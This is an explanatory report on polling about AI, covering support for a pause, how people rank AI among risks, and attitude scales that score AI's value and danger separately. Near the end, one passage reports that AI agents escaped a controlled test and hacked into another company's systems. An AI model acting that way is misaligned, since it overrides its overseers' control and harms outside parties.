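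A rough calculation shows how the two polls could be consistent. Suppose that everyone in Quinnipiac's 30% would choose Politico's pause, and that almost nobody who wants to keep going would. The other 18 points would then have to come from the 47% who want a slowdown, so a little under 40% of that group would accept a pause if they couldn't have a slowdown. The rest would say "continue" or "don't know". Neither 48% nor 77% is the true level of support for restraint, because the 48% leaves out many people who want AI to slow down and the 77% includes people who would oppose a pause.

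Support for a pause seems to have changed less than concern about the pace. In April 2023, shortly after an open letter called for a six-month halt to some AI research, YouGov found 58% to 61% in favour, depending on the wording. Rethink Priorities (2023) used a more neutral wording, which said only that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter and that others disagreed. It estimated that 51% supported a pause and 25% opposed one. Politico's 48% and 31% are close to that, although Politico asked about pausing AI development generally, a bigger step than halting some research.

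In 2023, Rethink Priorities found no clear difference between the parties' views on a pause. In Politico's poll, 58% of Harris voters wanted a pause and 28% wanted to continue, compared with 44% and 40% of Trump voters.

The Future of Life Institute (2025), the advocacy group that organised the 2023 letter, reports higher support for a pause. In its October 2025 survey analysis, just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe, and nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. These add up to well over 100%, so more than a third of respondents must have backed both. They may have wanted a pause followed by slow development, or they may have been approving anything that sounded cautious.

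Safety rules are more popular than any of these limits on pace. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 91% said it was important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI, including 74% who said it was very important. Making companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development" was favoured by 86% and opposed by 9%. That question is a weak test of how much people would give up for safety, because 77% of the same respondents wanted AI companies to slow down or stop anyway.

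### Keeping ahead of China

Most Americans in the CBS News poll also thought that the United States must develop AI faster than China. That is hard to do while slowing down, unless China slows down too or the United States is far enough ahead to give up some of its lead. Respondents may have had one of these conditions in mind, or they may have answered each question separately without noticing the conflict.

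Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a December 2025 poll that asked 1,001 registered voters to choose between two approaches to AI. Eight in 10 preferred a careful approach that manages the risks, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. The word "careful" probably attracted some people, but the margin is so wide that many voters who care about beating China must still put safety first when they can have only one.

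AP-NORC asked respondents to rate several goals for the government separately. About 8 in 10 said keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important, and about as many said the same about protecting the country's workforce. About half gave that rating to promoting technological innovation, and slightly fewer gave it to competing with China. Republicans rated competition with China higher than Democrats did, while majorities of both parties wanted human control and protection for workers.

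Americans therefore consider AI's progress important in that many want its medical benefits and don't want China to lead. But they rate controlling AI and protecting jobs as more important, and most would accept slower progress to achieve them.

### Agreeing that AI risk is a priority

In polls, most people agree with statements that AI's risks are important. In the 2023 AIMS survey by the Sentience Institute, a research organisation that tracks attitudes to AI, 72% agreed that AI safety is one of the most important issues in the world. Majorities in three polls that year also agreed with a statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, that placed extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In the Rethink Priorities poll, 59% agreed and 26% disagreed.

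Statements like these don't require respondents to rank issues, so someone can agree that AI safety is one of the world's most important issues and say the same about cancer, hunger and crime. Agreement bias would also inflate all of these results.

To find out why people disagreed, Rethink Priorities put the extinction statement to a new sample and asked for explanations. In Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, 31.2% of the new sample disagreed, and the researchers sorted their comments by theme:

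- 36% of the dissenters said other problems mattered more, and many of them named climate change. Younger dissenters gave this reason more often (43.3%) than older ones (27.8%).
- 23.4% didn't believe that AI would cause extinction, though some of them expected it to do other kinds of harm.
- 21.6% said that AI wasn't a threat yet. One recalled writing a research paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and another couldn't get Siri, Apple's voice assistant, to take dictation reliably.
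- 8.8% said that people would keep AI under control, and another 8.8% pointed to its benefits.
- 5% thought AI incapable of such harm, often because it has no feelings or will of its own, and 2.9% dismissed the idea as science fiction.

Many of the people who disagreed objected to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. Several said that AI was a real issue but that ranking it with nuclear war went too far. The total for disagreement includes both these people and those who think the whole idea of danger comes from films. The wording is ambiguous, because "alongside" could mean that AI matters as much as nuclear war or only that it belongs somewhere on the same list.

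Of the objections, progress in AI is most likely to have weakened "not yet". Many who raised it treated the limits of 2023's systems as reason enough not to worry, without saying why those limits would last. If Rethink Priorities repeated the exercise now, fewer people might give this reason, though some could have switched to another.

### AI among the causes of extinction

AI ranks much lower when people have to compare it with other dangers. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 American adults to pick the most likely cause of human extinction from a list. It estimated that 42% of the public would choose nuclear war, 8% a pandemic and 4% AI. AI ranked last of the five named causes, which also included climate change, in second place, and an asteroid impact.

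That 4% is compatible with the 22% in the same survey who thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 50 years, because respondents could give only their top answer. Someone who gives AI a 20% chance of ending humanity and nuclear war a 25% chance is very worried about AI but would choose nuclear war.

The competition also affects who chooses AI. In that survey, an estimated 6% of Republicans and 3% of Democrats picked it. Each person could choose only one option, and Democrats were far more likely to choose climate change, which left fewer of them to pick anything else. The higher Republican figure therefore doesn't show that Republicans feared AI more.

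In Britain, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 adults to name, without a list to choose from, the three things they thought most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. The survey ran from 31 July to 2 August 2024. After weighting, 58% mentioned climate change, 42% nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction, 37% pandemics and 25% cosmic events such as asteroids. AI came up in 9% of people's answers, about as often as natural disasters (10%). The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch advocacy group, had earlier asked a similar open question and found that about 7% of people named AI in the United States and 11% in the Netherlands.

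A YouGov poll of Britons in 2023 used a list and let people choose up to three causes:

| Cause of extinction | Britons who wrote it down, 2024 | Britons who chose it from YouGov's list, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 58% | 38% |
| Nuclear war or weapons of mass destruction | 42% | 55% |
| Pandemics | 37% | 29% |
| Asteroids and other cosmic events | 25% | 20% |
| AI | 9% | 17% |

Most people in the open survey filled in all three blanks, while YouGov's respondents chose about two causes on average. That should have made every figure in YouGov's poll lower, and most were, but AI's was almost twice as high. Rethink Priorities suggests two explanations, both of which it calls speculative. People may not think of AI until they see it on a list, which would mean that the danger seems plausible to them but isn't on their minds. Or they may think of it but leave it out for fear of looking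 silly, which would mean that open questions miss some of the people who worry about AI.

The April survey in the United States also suggests that AI wasn't on people's minds in 2023. Rethink Priorities asked how much people worried in their daily lives about AI's negative effects on themselves and society. An estimated 72% worried only a little or not at all, 21% a fair amount, and fewer than 10% a lot or more. Nearly half the public told YouGov that month that they were concerned about AI ending the human race, but most of them probably didn't worry about it much in their daily lives.

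These extinction rankings all predate the public argument of autumn 2026, so they can't show whether AI has moved up since.

### AI among Americans' fears

Chapman University's annual survey of American fears suggests that AI now ranks high when people see it on a list. In the 2026 edition, AI harming the political process came third and AI hurting the economy seventh, both above climate change, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026). Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* reports that 51.9% were afraid or very afraid of AI harming politics and 49.7% of it hurting the economy. Corrupt government officials came first at 61.1%, followed by American involvement in another world war at 58%.

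Marketplace reported that AI fears had entered the top ten for the first time, but they could hardly have ranked there before 2026, when Chapman's researchers first asked specifically about AI. The exact rankings also mean little. Only 2.2 points separate third from seventh, and with 1,221 respondents, each figure has a margin of sampling error of nearly 3 points, before any allowance for weighting. Fear of a loved one falling seriously ill, at 51.8%, was practically as common as fear of AI harming politics.

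AI has probably still risen among the public's concerns since 2018, when it ranked at or near the bottom of the 15 global risks in Zhang and Dafoe's survey. Their respondents thought harm from AI would be about as severe as a failure to address climate change, but less likely. They were considering only the next ten years, so anyone who expected the harm later would have given a low rating. Chapman's respondents rated how much they feared damage to politics and the economy, which is easier to picture than a global catastrophe.

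### AI among political issues

In 2023, fewer than 1% of Americans named AI when Gallup asked an open question about the country's most important problem. Gallup (2026) has no separate category for AI. The closest, "advancement of computers/technology", reached 1% in April 2026 and rounded to zero in the other six months from January to July. In July, that meant fewer than six people in a sample of 1,200, while 28% named the government or poor leadership and 12% named immigration.

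The category was at 1% in the next two surveys in Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, which were the August and September surveys if Gallup kept to its monthly schedule. Gallup usually does most of its September interviews in the first half of the month, so they may have missed most of that month's surge of attention to AI. The results rule out a large rise in unprompted concern before the surge, but not during it.

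The category probably misses some concern about AI. A person who expects AI to take their job might answer "unemployment", and one who is angry that Washington won't regulate AI might answer "the government". A better reason not to read 1% as indifference is that the environment, pollution and climate change together also came to 1% in July, yet climate change was the most common answer when Britons listed causes of extinction. People asked about the country's problems "today" tend to name prices and politicians, and leave out slower dangers they may consider much worse.

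Other polls in 2026 placed AI on a list of issues or limited how many issues people could choose. The differences are large:

| Poll | What people did | AI's share | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, October | Said which issues were among the most important for their vote | 35% | Economy, 85% |
| The Argument, May–June | Chose their top two issues | 6% | – |
| Gallup, July | Named the country's most important problem in their own words | Under 0.5% | Government, 28% |

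The AP-NORC figures come from EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). AP-NORC's respondents could name many issues. The five that EconoTimes reports, which include AI, the cost of living, health care and the war with Iran, add up to 337%, so respondents named more than three issues on average. AI came well behind the other four, the lowest of which was the war at 64%. The gap between 35% and 6% may also partly reflect timing, because AP-NORC interviewed people after the September warnings and The Argument interviewed them before.

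The Argument's poll shows most directly that people can take AI's danger seriously without making it a priority. Jain (2026) reports in *NEW POLL* that a quarter of registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but didn't rank it among their top two issues. Voters may choose the issues they think an election can change, or the ones that affect them this month, rather than the worst thing that could happen. Someone who expects extinction in 40 years may therefore put a more immediate concern first, such as paying the rent.

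Voters also need to see a difference between the parties on an issue before it can decide their vote. AP-NORC found that few Americans thought either party had an advantage in handling AI, even though 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of it. Someone deeply worried about AI who expects the same from both parties has little reason to call it a voting issue, so questions about voting probably understate how much people care about AI.

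Data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI, make AI a local issue that voters can act on. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 72% opposed building one in their community and 21% supported it. In a Gallup poll of registered voters from 1 to 19 October, 30% said data-centre construction was extremely important to their vote for Congress, compared with 47% for the situation in Iran, where the US had been at war.

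## Whether the same people call AI both important and dangerous

Most Americans want AI to slow down rather than stop, which suggests that many of them see both value and danger in it. Separate polls on value and danger can't show how many people hold both views. If 40% call AI valuable and 60% call it dangerous, the two groups might not overlap at all, or everyone who calls AI valuable might also call it dangerous.

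Anyone who calls AI important because its risks are among the country's worst problems must also think it dangerous. People who call it important because of the good it can do may or may not see danger in it. Many people could rate both its value and its danger high if these are separate attitudes, but hardly anyone would if they are opposite ends of one scale.

### Pew's two ratings

In June 2025, the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 American adults to rate AI's benefits for society and, separately, its risks. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports that 57% rated the risks high or very high, 25% rated the benefits that way, and 15% of all adults rated both that way.

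If the two ratings were unrelated, the share who rated both high would be 0.57 × 0.25, or about 14%. The actual share is almost the same:

| | Risks high | Risks not high | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits high | 15% | 10% | 25% |
| Benefits not high | 42% | 33% | 75% |
| Total | 57% | 43% | 100% |

People who rated AI's benefits high were only slightly more likely than everyone else to rate its risks high (60% compared with 56%). Most people who rated the risks high didn't rate the benefits high, because few people overall did.

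Rounding makes it impossible to tell whether the ratings are exactly independent. If they were, the unrounded shares behind 57% and 25% would give an overlap of between 13.8% and 14.7%, while the reported 15% could be anything from 14.5% to 15.5%. Sampling error adds as much as 1.6 points of uncertainty either way.

The table counts people who weren't sure as "not high". They were 11% of the sample for risks and 15% for benefits. Someone unsure about both lands in the bottom right cell, which makes the two ratings look more positively related than they are. If everyone who was unsure about the risks was also unsure about the benefits, then 85% of adults gave both ratings, and about 16% or 17% of all adults would rate both high by chance. In that case, the actual 15% is slightly lower than expected, so people with an opinion may have a weak tendency to see lower risks when they see high benefits.

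The cut-off matters much more. Another 41% rated the benefits medium and 26% rated the risks medium, so 66% saw at least medium benefits and 83% saw at least medium risks. Because these shares add up to 149%, at least 49% of adults must have seen both, compared with 15% under the stricter cut-off.

Psychologists use "ambivalence" to mean holding both favourable and unfavourable views of the same thing. In the same survey, 38% said that AI's growing use in daily life made them equally excited and concerned. That is more than twice the 15%, probably because people who are only mildly excited and mildly concerned can also choose that answer.

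A British survey found even more ambivalence about chatbots. In *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), 77% agreed that they felt enthusiastic about the possible benefits and 70% that they felt worried about the potential risks. If everyone answered both questions, at least 47% agreed with both. The same people averaged 56.7 on a slider from 0 (AI will do more harm) to 100 (more benefit), which on its own would suggest that they had only mild feelings about AI.

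### Why people see risks and benefits

Pew Research Center also asked people to explain their ratings in their own words (*Americans on the risks, benefits of AI*). Among those who rated the risks high, 27% said AI would erode human abilities and connections, for example by making people lazy. Another 18% mentioned damage to accurate information, 17% doubted that people could control AI, and 11% mentioned crime and other malicious uses. Among those who rated the benefits high, 41% mentioned efficiency and 23% mentioned an expansion of human and technological abilities, such as faster medical progress.

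These percentages are shares of the people who gave high ratings. Among all adults, about 15% cited the erosion of human abilities, about 10% cited efficiency, and about 10% cited loss of control. Pew asked only for the main reason, so more people may say they worry about losing control of AI if asked about it directly.

The most common reasons for rating AI important and for rating it dangerous both concern AI doing work that people used to do themselves. One man in his thirties valued the time this saves. A woman of about the same age thought that overcoming hardships was "essential to forming our character". Someone can hold both views without contradiction.

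### Building a scale with two scores

Each of Pew's ratings comes from a single question. An attitude scale, which combines answers to several questions, is more stable and lets researchers test whether those answers reflect one attitude or two.

*Initial validation of the General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale* describes how Schepman and Rodway, two psychologists at the University of Chester, developed the scale (GAAIS). They began by writing 32 statements on themes from earlier research, half of them favourable, such as "Artificial Intelligence is exciting", and half unfavourable, such as "I think Artificial Intelligence is dangerous". In May 2019 they asked 100 British adults, nearly all of them in work, to rate the statements on a five-point agreement scale. They excluded one man who failed all 11 attention checks.

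Of the remaining 99 people, 86 agreed that AI has many beneficial applications and 38 agreed that it is dangerous. At least 25 of those 38 must therefore have agreed with both statements.

Schepman and Rodway then reversed the scores for the unfavourable statements, so that a high number always meant a favourable view. Next they used factor analysis, which finds groups of statements whose answers rise and fall together. If people who find AI exciting also tend to be impressed by it, both answers are taken as signs of one underlying attitude, called a factor. Each statement's loading measures how closely it follows a factor. The researchers removed seven statements that were only weakly related to the rest, then five more that had loadings below 0.4 or followed two factors about equally.

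The 20 remaining statements formed two factors, one with 12 favourable statements and one with 8 unfavourable ones. The "dangerous" statement had the highest loading on the unfavourable factor, at 0.75. If value and danger were two ends of one attitude, all 20 statements should have formed a single factor once the unfavourable ones were reverse-scored. The two factors correlated at 0.59, so people who liked AI more tended to fear it less, but with many exceptions. In a further test, one general factor accounted for only 48% of the variance the statements shared, below the usual 85% threshold for using a single score. Schepman and Rodway therefore advise against combining all the statements into one total.

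Later studies found the same structure as the first, which used a small sample of 99 people to sort 32 statements. Schepman and Rodway (2022), in *The General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS)*, tested the scale on 304 new people in 2021. Two factors fitted the answers much better than one, and the correlation between the halves was only 0.40. Schepman and Rodway (2026), in *Validation of the Short General Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Scale*, tested a ten-statement version, partly on a representative British sample of 500, and it still has two halves. The *Artificial Intelligence Attitudes Inventory (AIAI)*, which started from 96 statements and the answers of 604 American adults, also has two halves.

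### Reliability

The usual check on a scale's reliability is Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer the statements that are supposed to belong together:

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the statements' variances / variance of the total score)

Here k is the number of statements, and the variance measures how much people's answers differ. If the answers to different statements are unrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the separate variances, and alpha is 0. If people who score high on one statement also score high on the others, the totals vary much more and alpha approaches 1. Researchers often treat 0.7 as the minimum acceptable value. The favourable half of the GAAIS had an alpha of 0.88 in both studies, and the unfavourable half had 0.83 in the first and 0.82 in the second.

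A high alpha doesn't show that a scale measures only one thing, partly because alpha rises with the number of statements. If we assume that responses to every statement vary equally, we can estimate from the 2021 results that alpha for all 20 GAAIS statements together is about 0.88. That is as high as for the favourable half alone, even though two factors fit the data much better than one.

Alpha also measures consistency only within a single sitting. When Australian researchers gave the scale to the same people twice, answers were strongly consistent for just 12 of the 20 statements, according to *Assessing the Psychometric Properties of Two Instruments Measuring Attitudes Towards AI* (2026).

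### A scale with one score

On the AIAS-4, people rate four statements about AI from 1 to 10. The original version in Grassini (2023), *Development and validation of the AI attitude scale (AIAS-4)*, had four favourable statements, such as "I believe that AI will improve my life", and one unfavourable one, "I think AI technology is a threat to humans". Among 230 British adults, reverse-scored ratings of the threat statement had correlations of only 0.15 to 0.34 with ratings of the others. Grassini dropped it, and the scale's internal consistency (alpha) rose from 0.83 to 0.90. In a second sample of 300 Americans, the remaining four statements fitted a single factor well.

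Grassini's figures are enough to calculate alpha. The standard deviations of the four statements were 2.27, 2.42, 2.33 and 1.99, and their squares add up to 20.4. The average of the four answers had a standard deviation of 1.99, so their total had a standard deviation of 4 × 1.99, or 7.96, and a variance of 63.4. Alpha is therefore 4/3 × (1 − 20.4/63.4), or 0.90.

The AIAS-4 can give a single score because Grassini removed the only statement about danger. Grassini suggests that people may have misunderstood the statement, or that it measured fear rather than a general attitude. We would expect the second explanation if value and danger are separate attitudes. The remaining statements reliably measure whether people expect AI to be useful and good, but a low score could come from fear, boredom or having no use for AI.

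Two invented people illustrate what a single score loses. Helen, a radiographer, thinks that AI will catch cancers doctors miss and also that it could escape human control. On the GAAIS, she strongly agrees with half of the favourable statements and somewhat agrees with the rest, so she scores 4.5 out of 5 on the favourable statements. She answers the unfavourable statements the same way, which gives her 1.5 on those after reversal. Martin is neutral about everything except six favourable statements, with which he somewhat agrees.

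| | Helen | Martin |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable half (1 to 5) | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Unfavourable half, reversed (1 to 5) | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| All 20 statements added up (20 to 100) | 66 | 66 |

Helen has strong and conflicting views and Martin has hardly any, yet they get the same total. Some studies use that total anyway, including *AI literacy and attitudes among maternal and child health nurses*, a survey of Chinese nurses. Others, such as *Determinants of medical students' attitudes toward artificial intelligence*, follow the developers' advice and keep the two halves of the scale separate.

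The AIAS-4 would not measure Helen's fear at all. If she rated its four statements 8, 9, 10 and 7, she would score 8.5, far above the British average of 5.5, and seem purely enthusiastic. If the threat statement were restored and she rated it 9, that rating would count as 2 after reversal, and she would still score 7.2.

Sorting people into types can run into the same difficulty. *Conditional Values* (2026) describes work by Shum and Lau, who in 2024 divided respondents into enthusiasts, sceptics and the indecisive. The indecisive group could contain both Helens and Martins, depending on how the researchers formed it. *Conditional Values* also points out that groups based on answers about AI are bound to differ in their attitudes to AI, so finding such groups proves little.

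A single score is still useful when a survey has room for only a few questions. *Measuring Public Opinion Towards Artificial Intelligence* argues that some existing scales are too long, too inconsistent or only about negative attitudes, and presents a six-item scale that gives one score. Such a scale can track whether the public is becoming more positive about AI, but it can't show how many people are like Helen.

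### Seeing a threat and feeling afraid

The unfavourable half of the GAAIS mixes judgements with feelings. "I think Artificial Intelligence is dangerous" is a judgement, but another statement describes shivering with discomfort. Kieslich, Lünich and Marcinkowski (2020), in *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)*, separate the two. They argue that people feel fear when they see a threat and doubt that they can cope with it. A zoo visitor, for example, knows that a tiger could kill them but stays calm because it is in a cage.

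In autumn 2019, 891 members of a German online panel answered a survey about AI. Of these, 82% had the highest school-leaving certificate, so the sample doesn't represent Germany. Each person answered questions about AI in lending, hiring or medicine, assigned at random. They rated how threatening it would be for AI to recognise something, predict it, recommend an action or make the decision, from 1 ("non-threatening") to 5 ("very threatening"). They also reported how afraid, frightened and anxious they felt.

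Each function had three versions of the question, such as AI that would "recommend", "propose" or "suggest" a medical treatment. Alphas for the four functions ran from 0.81 to 0.92, which is less impressive than it sounds, because people naturally give similar answers to near-synonyms. The average ratings for one version of each question were:

| What AI would do | Lending | Hiring | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
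| Detect | 3.0 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Forecast | 2.9 | 3.8 | 2.3 |
| Recommend | 3.1 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Decide | 4.1 | 4.4 | 4.0 |

People who saw more threat reported more fear. The link was small for each function (standardised effects of 0.13 to 0.20), but the effects add up for someone who finds all four threatening. Kieslich and colleagues measured threat and fear in the same questionnaire, so they can't show that one causes the other. But because the link is weak, a poll about fear will miss many people who think AI is dangerous and feel fairly calm about it.

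### Could agreement bias explain the two halves?

Agreement bias could split a scale into two factors even if people had only one attitude to AI. Someone who agrees with every statement agrees both that AI is exciting and that it is sinister. When the unfavourable items are reverse-scored, that person scores high on the favourable items and low on the unfavourable ones. Such answers strengthen the correlations within each set of items and weaken those between the sets, which can lead factor analysis to separate them.

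The published figures for the 2021 study imply an average correlation of about 0.37 between two GAAIS statements from the same half and about 0.17 between two from opposite halves. Agreement bias raises the first number and lowers the second by the same amount. If all the statements would otherwise have had a correlation of 0.27 with each other, a bias that accounted for only a tenth of the variation in people's answers would be enough to produce this pattern.

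Schepman and Rodway can point out that the two halves correlate differently with other measures. Optimism about technology had a correlation of 0.58 with the favourable half and 0.22 with the unfavourable half. For insecurity about technology, the correlations were 0.20 and 0.35. But the technology questionnaire also has favourable and unfavourable statements, so people who agree with every statement would produce the same pattern.

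Their personality results are better evidence, because the personality questionnaire balances statements for and against each trait, so a tendency to agree with any statement should mostly cancel out. Agreeable and conscientious people were more forgiving of AI's drawbacks in particular.

In a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, reported in *Beyond Killer Robots*, people who saw more risk in AI were more supportive of its military use, as were people who saw more benefit. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) had expected those who saw more risk to be less supportive. Some people may think their own army can't do without a dangerous technology, which is close to the explanation Jungherr and colleagues suggest. A habit of rating everything highly could also have contributed.

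Pew's ratings best answer the objection because Pew didn't ask people to agree or disagree with a statement. Some people may rate everything high, but they would have to be very common to make two opposed ratings look unrelated. If Pew's ratings had been as strongly opposed as the two halves of the GAAIS were in 2021, only about 9% of adults would have rated both high, assuming that attitudes follow a bell curve. In fact, 15% did. Single questions are noisier than scales, which weakens any measured relationship between them, so the two attitudes are probably mildly opposed, less than in the GAAIS but more than in Pew's ratings.

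### Different things called AI

Helen may be thinking of cancer scans when she calls AI valuable and of a system that nobody can switch off when she calls it dangerous. She would then have separate opinions about two technologies called AI, rather than mixed feelings about one. The German results make this plausible, since AI that detects diseases got an average threat rating of 1.8 and AI that decides whom to hire got 4.4. Kieslich and colleagues also cite a British survey in which a quarter of people confused AI with robots.

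Researchers try to reduce the problem by telling people what they mean by AI. The GAAIS defines it as devices that can do tasks usually requiring human intelligence, which people can still interpret in many ways. Grassini described virtual assistants, recommendation systems, grammar checkers and chatbots before asking any questions. These examples make the subject clearer, but they may also have made AI seem safer, because few people think of a grammar checker as a threat to humans.

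General attitudes to AI do reflect opinions about particular uses. In the 2019 study, Schepman and Rodway took 42 applications of AI from newspaper stories, including one that helps to detect life on other planets and one that listens to couples' conversations to predict break-ups. How comfortable people felt with these applications strongly predicted their general attitudes. So answers about "AI" are informative, even if they average over very different uses.

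People can call AI both valuable and dangerous while thinking of different systems, and they may want something different from people who are torn about a single system. Someone who values medical AI and fears only autonomous AI could support the first and a ban on the second, while someone who thinks the same system will cure diseases and endanger humanity has to decide how much danger to accept for the cures.

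## Whether AI or human beings are the greater danger

People who call AI dangerous may be thinking of the machines, the people who build and use them, or both. Pollsters have tried to separate these concerns with three questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether human or artificial intelligence is the greater threat to humanity. The second, which covers only harm involving AI, is whether people who misuse it are more worrying than AI that acts on its own. The third is whether a person or an AI system should make a particular decision, such as who gets a loan.

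A person's answer to one of these questions is a poor guide to their answers to the others. For example, Ruth, an invented voter, thinks humanity will most likely end in a nuclear war, so she would call human intelligence the greater threat. She might also doubt that criminals will gain much from AI, and worry more about a system that escapes its makers. She might still trust AI more than a tired radiologist to read her scan.

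### Human intelligence or artificial intelligence

Pollsters have rarely asked directly whether AI or human beings are the greater danger, and the clearest example is ten years old. In CBS News' *60 Minutes/Vanity Fair poll* (2016), two in three Americans said human intelligence posed the greater threat to humanity, and 30% said artificial intelligence did. Interviewers phoned a random sample of 1,021 adults on landlines and mobiles between 5 and 9 February 2016, in English and Spanish. The margin of error was ±4 percentage points.

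The lead is too large to be due to chance, but the poll wasn't entirely serious. In another question, 4% of respondents chose the answer that AI research would make God angry, and in a third, they chose where to hide from a robot army. Some respondents may have treated the threat question as a joke too.

"Human intelligence" is also vague. It could mean the people who control nuclear weapons or the scientists who build AI, so someone who feared AI and blamed its inventors could reasonably have given either answer. CBS News's commentary similarly calls the two threats "two sides of the same coin" because human intelligence produces artificial intelligence.

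The interviews also took place more than six years before ChatGPT's release. Eight in ten respondents thought computers could never be truly alive, and 53% thought computers would never be able to tell right from wrong. People who think of AI as a machine without judgement will tend to see its owners as the danger. Pollsters don't seem to have repeated the question since, so we don't know whether most Americans would still choose human intelligence as the greater threat.

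No one seems to have put the question specifically to workers either. The 2016 sample covered all adults, and the published results don't separate those in the workforce. We can still make a rough inference, because about six in ten American adults were working or looking for work that year. If workers had been evenly split, they would have supplied only 30 of the roughly 67 percentage points for human intelligence. For the other 37 to come from the remaining 40% of adults, more than nine in ten of them would have had to choose human intelligence. A gap that wide between workers and everyone else is implausible, so most workers probably chose human intelligence too.

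### People using AI or AI acting alone

A Quinnipiac University poll in September 2026 found that 52% of Americans were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity than about autonomous AI agents doing so, while 33% were more concerned about the agents. Another 2% volunteered that neither would harm humanity, and 12% gave no opinion.

The poll's margin of ±3.5 points applies to each of these shares and not to the gap between them. The gap is less certain, because a person who switches from one answer to the other lowers one share and raises the other. The 95% margin for a gap between two answers in the same sample is

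1.96 × √((p₁+p₂−(p₁−p₂)²)/n)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares and n is the number of respondents.

The formula comes from giving each person a score of 1 for choosing misuse, −1 for choosing autonomous agents and 0 for anything else. The average score is p₁−p₂, which is the gap. The average of the squared scores is p₁+p₂, since 1 and −1 both square to 1. The variance is the average square minus the square of the average, or p₁+p₂−(p₁−p₂)². Dividing that by n and taking the square root gives the standard error, and multiplying by 1.96 gives the 95% margin of error.

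Misuse led by 19 points in the Quinnipiac poll, with a plausible range of about 13 to 25. With 1,202 people interviewed, the lead's margin of error before weighting is 1.96 × √((0.85−0.0361)/1,202), or about ±5.1 points. Weighting widened the poll's ordinary margin from about ±2.8 to ±3.5 points, and widening the lead's margin in the same proportion gives about ±6.3.

Doubling the printed margin is a quick substitute for the formula. Here it gives ±7, which is slightly too wide, but a doubled margin is never too narrow. For the 2016 poll, the formula gives a margin of about ±7 on a lead of about 37 points.

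The poll recorded which danger concerned each person more, but not how much more. It therefore doesn't show that Americans were "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others, as Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac University, said in the poll's announcement. The result would be the same if the 52% were only slightly more worried about misuse while the 33% were terrified of rogue agents.

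About a week before Quinnipiac's poll, CBS News asked Americans about each danger separately. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use the models to harm others. Since both groups were majorities of the same sample, some people must have had both worries. Quinnipiac made respondents choose, so it counted such people only under their larger worry. Its 33% is therefore a poor estimate of how many Americans fear autonomous AI.

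Both polls came while AI escaping control was in the news. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, in which 69% said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Over the summer, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. In September, an Anthropic researcher publicly quit over fears that AI could wipe out humanity. These stories probably made people worry more about autonomous AI, so the lead for misuse might have been larger without them.

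Semafor's *Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds* (2025) reports that nearly nine in ten Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within 20 years, including 43% who thought it very likely. Gallup ran the poll with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that promotes American competitiveness in technology and so has some interest in the subject. People could give these answers without a strong opinion about AI, because governments already attack each other through computers, and anyone who expects that to continue will probably expect them to use the latest software.

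Most Americans also distrust the people who run AI companies. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 45% did not trust these leaders at all, 29% did not trust them much, and 24% trusted them some or a lot. In May, CBS News (2026) found that 78% thought AI companies encouraged people to use AI so that the companies could gain more power. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% worried that the companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society.

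Respondents could not easily express that distrust when answering Quinnipiac's question about harm to humanity. The option "AI being used by humans to do harm" suggests intent, and a firm that rushes out an unsafe agent is careless but isn't using the agent to hurt anyone. Some of the 33% who chose autonomous agents may therefore really be worried about human carelessness and blame the companies that release the agents.

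### Trusting AI or people with a decision

Polls about decisions measure trust in AI by asking people whether it would do a job well and whether they would let it do the job.

YouGov asked Americans how capable AI would be in a decade compared with people who do various jobs professionally:

| Task | AI better | About equal | AI worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 57% | 19% | 14% |
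| Predicting the weather | 48% | 24% | 17% |
| Creating software | 44% | 20% | 19% |
| Conducting scientific research | 34% | 22% | 27% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 32% | 23% | 32% |
| Writing news articles | 27% | 24% | 35% |
| Providing customer service | 25% | 21% | 42% |
| Driving cars | 23% | 23% | 42% |

The remaining respondents weren't sure. Expectations varied widely by task, so there is no general answer to whether people trust AI more than humans. For medical diagnosis, 55% thought AI would do at least as well as professionals.

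Most people would want a human involved in reading medical scans even if AI were proven more accurate. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 81% of respondents said they would want both AI and a human to read the scans in that case, 14% wanted only a human, and 3% wanted only AI.

Even someone who trusts AI more can sensibly want a doctor to read the scan too. If AI misses 5 tumours in 100, a doctor misses 10, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 1 tumour in 200. In practice they probably struggle with some of the same scans, and two readers raise more false alarms, but the doctor can still catch a tumour that the AI missed. Patients may also want someone who can explain the result and take responsibility for it.

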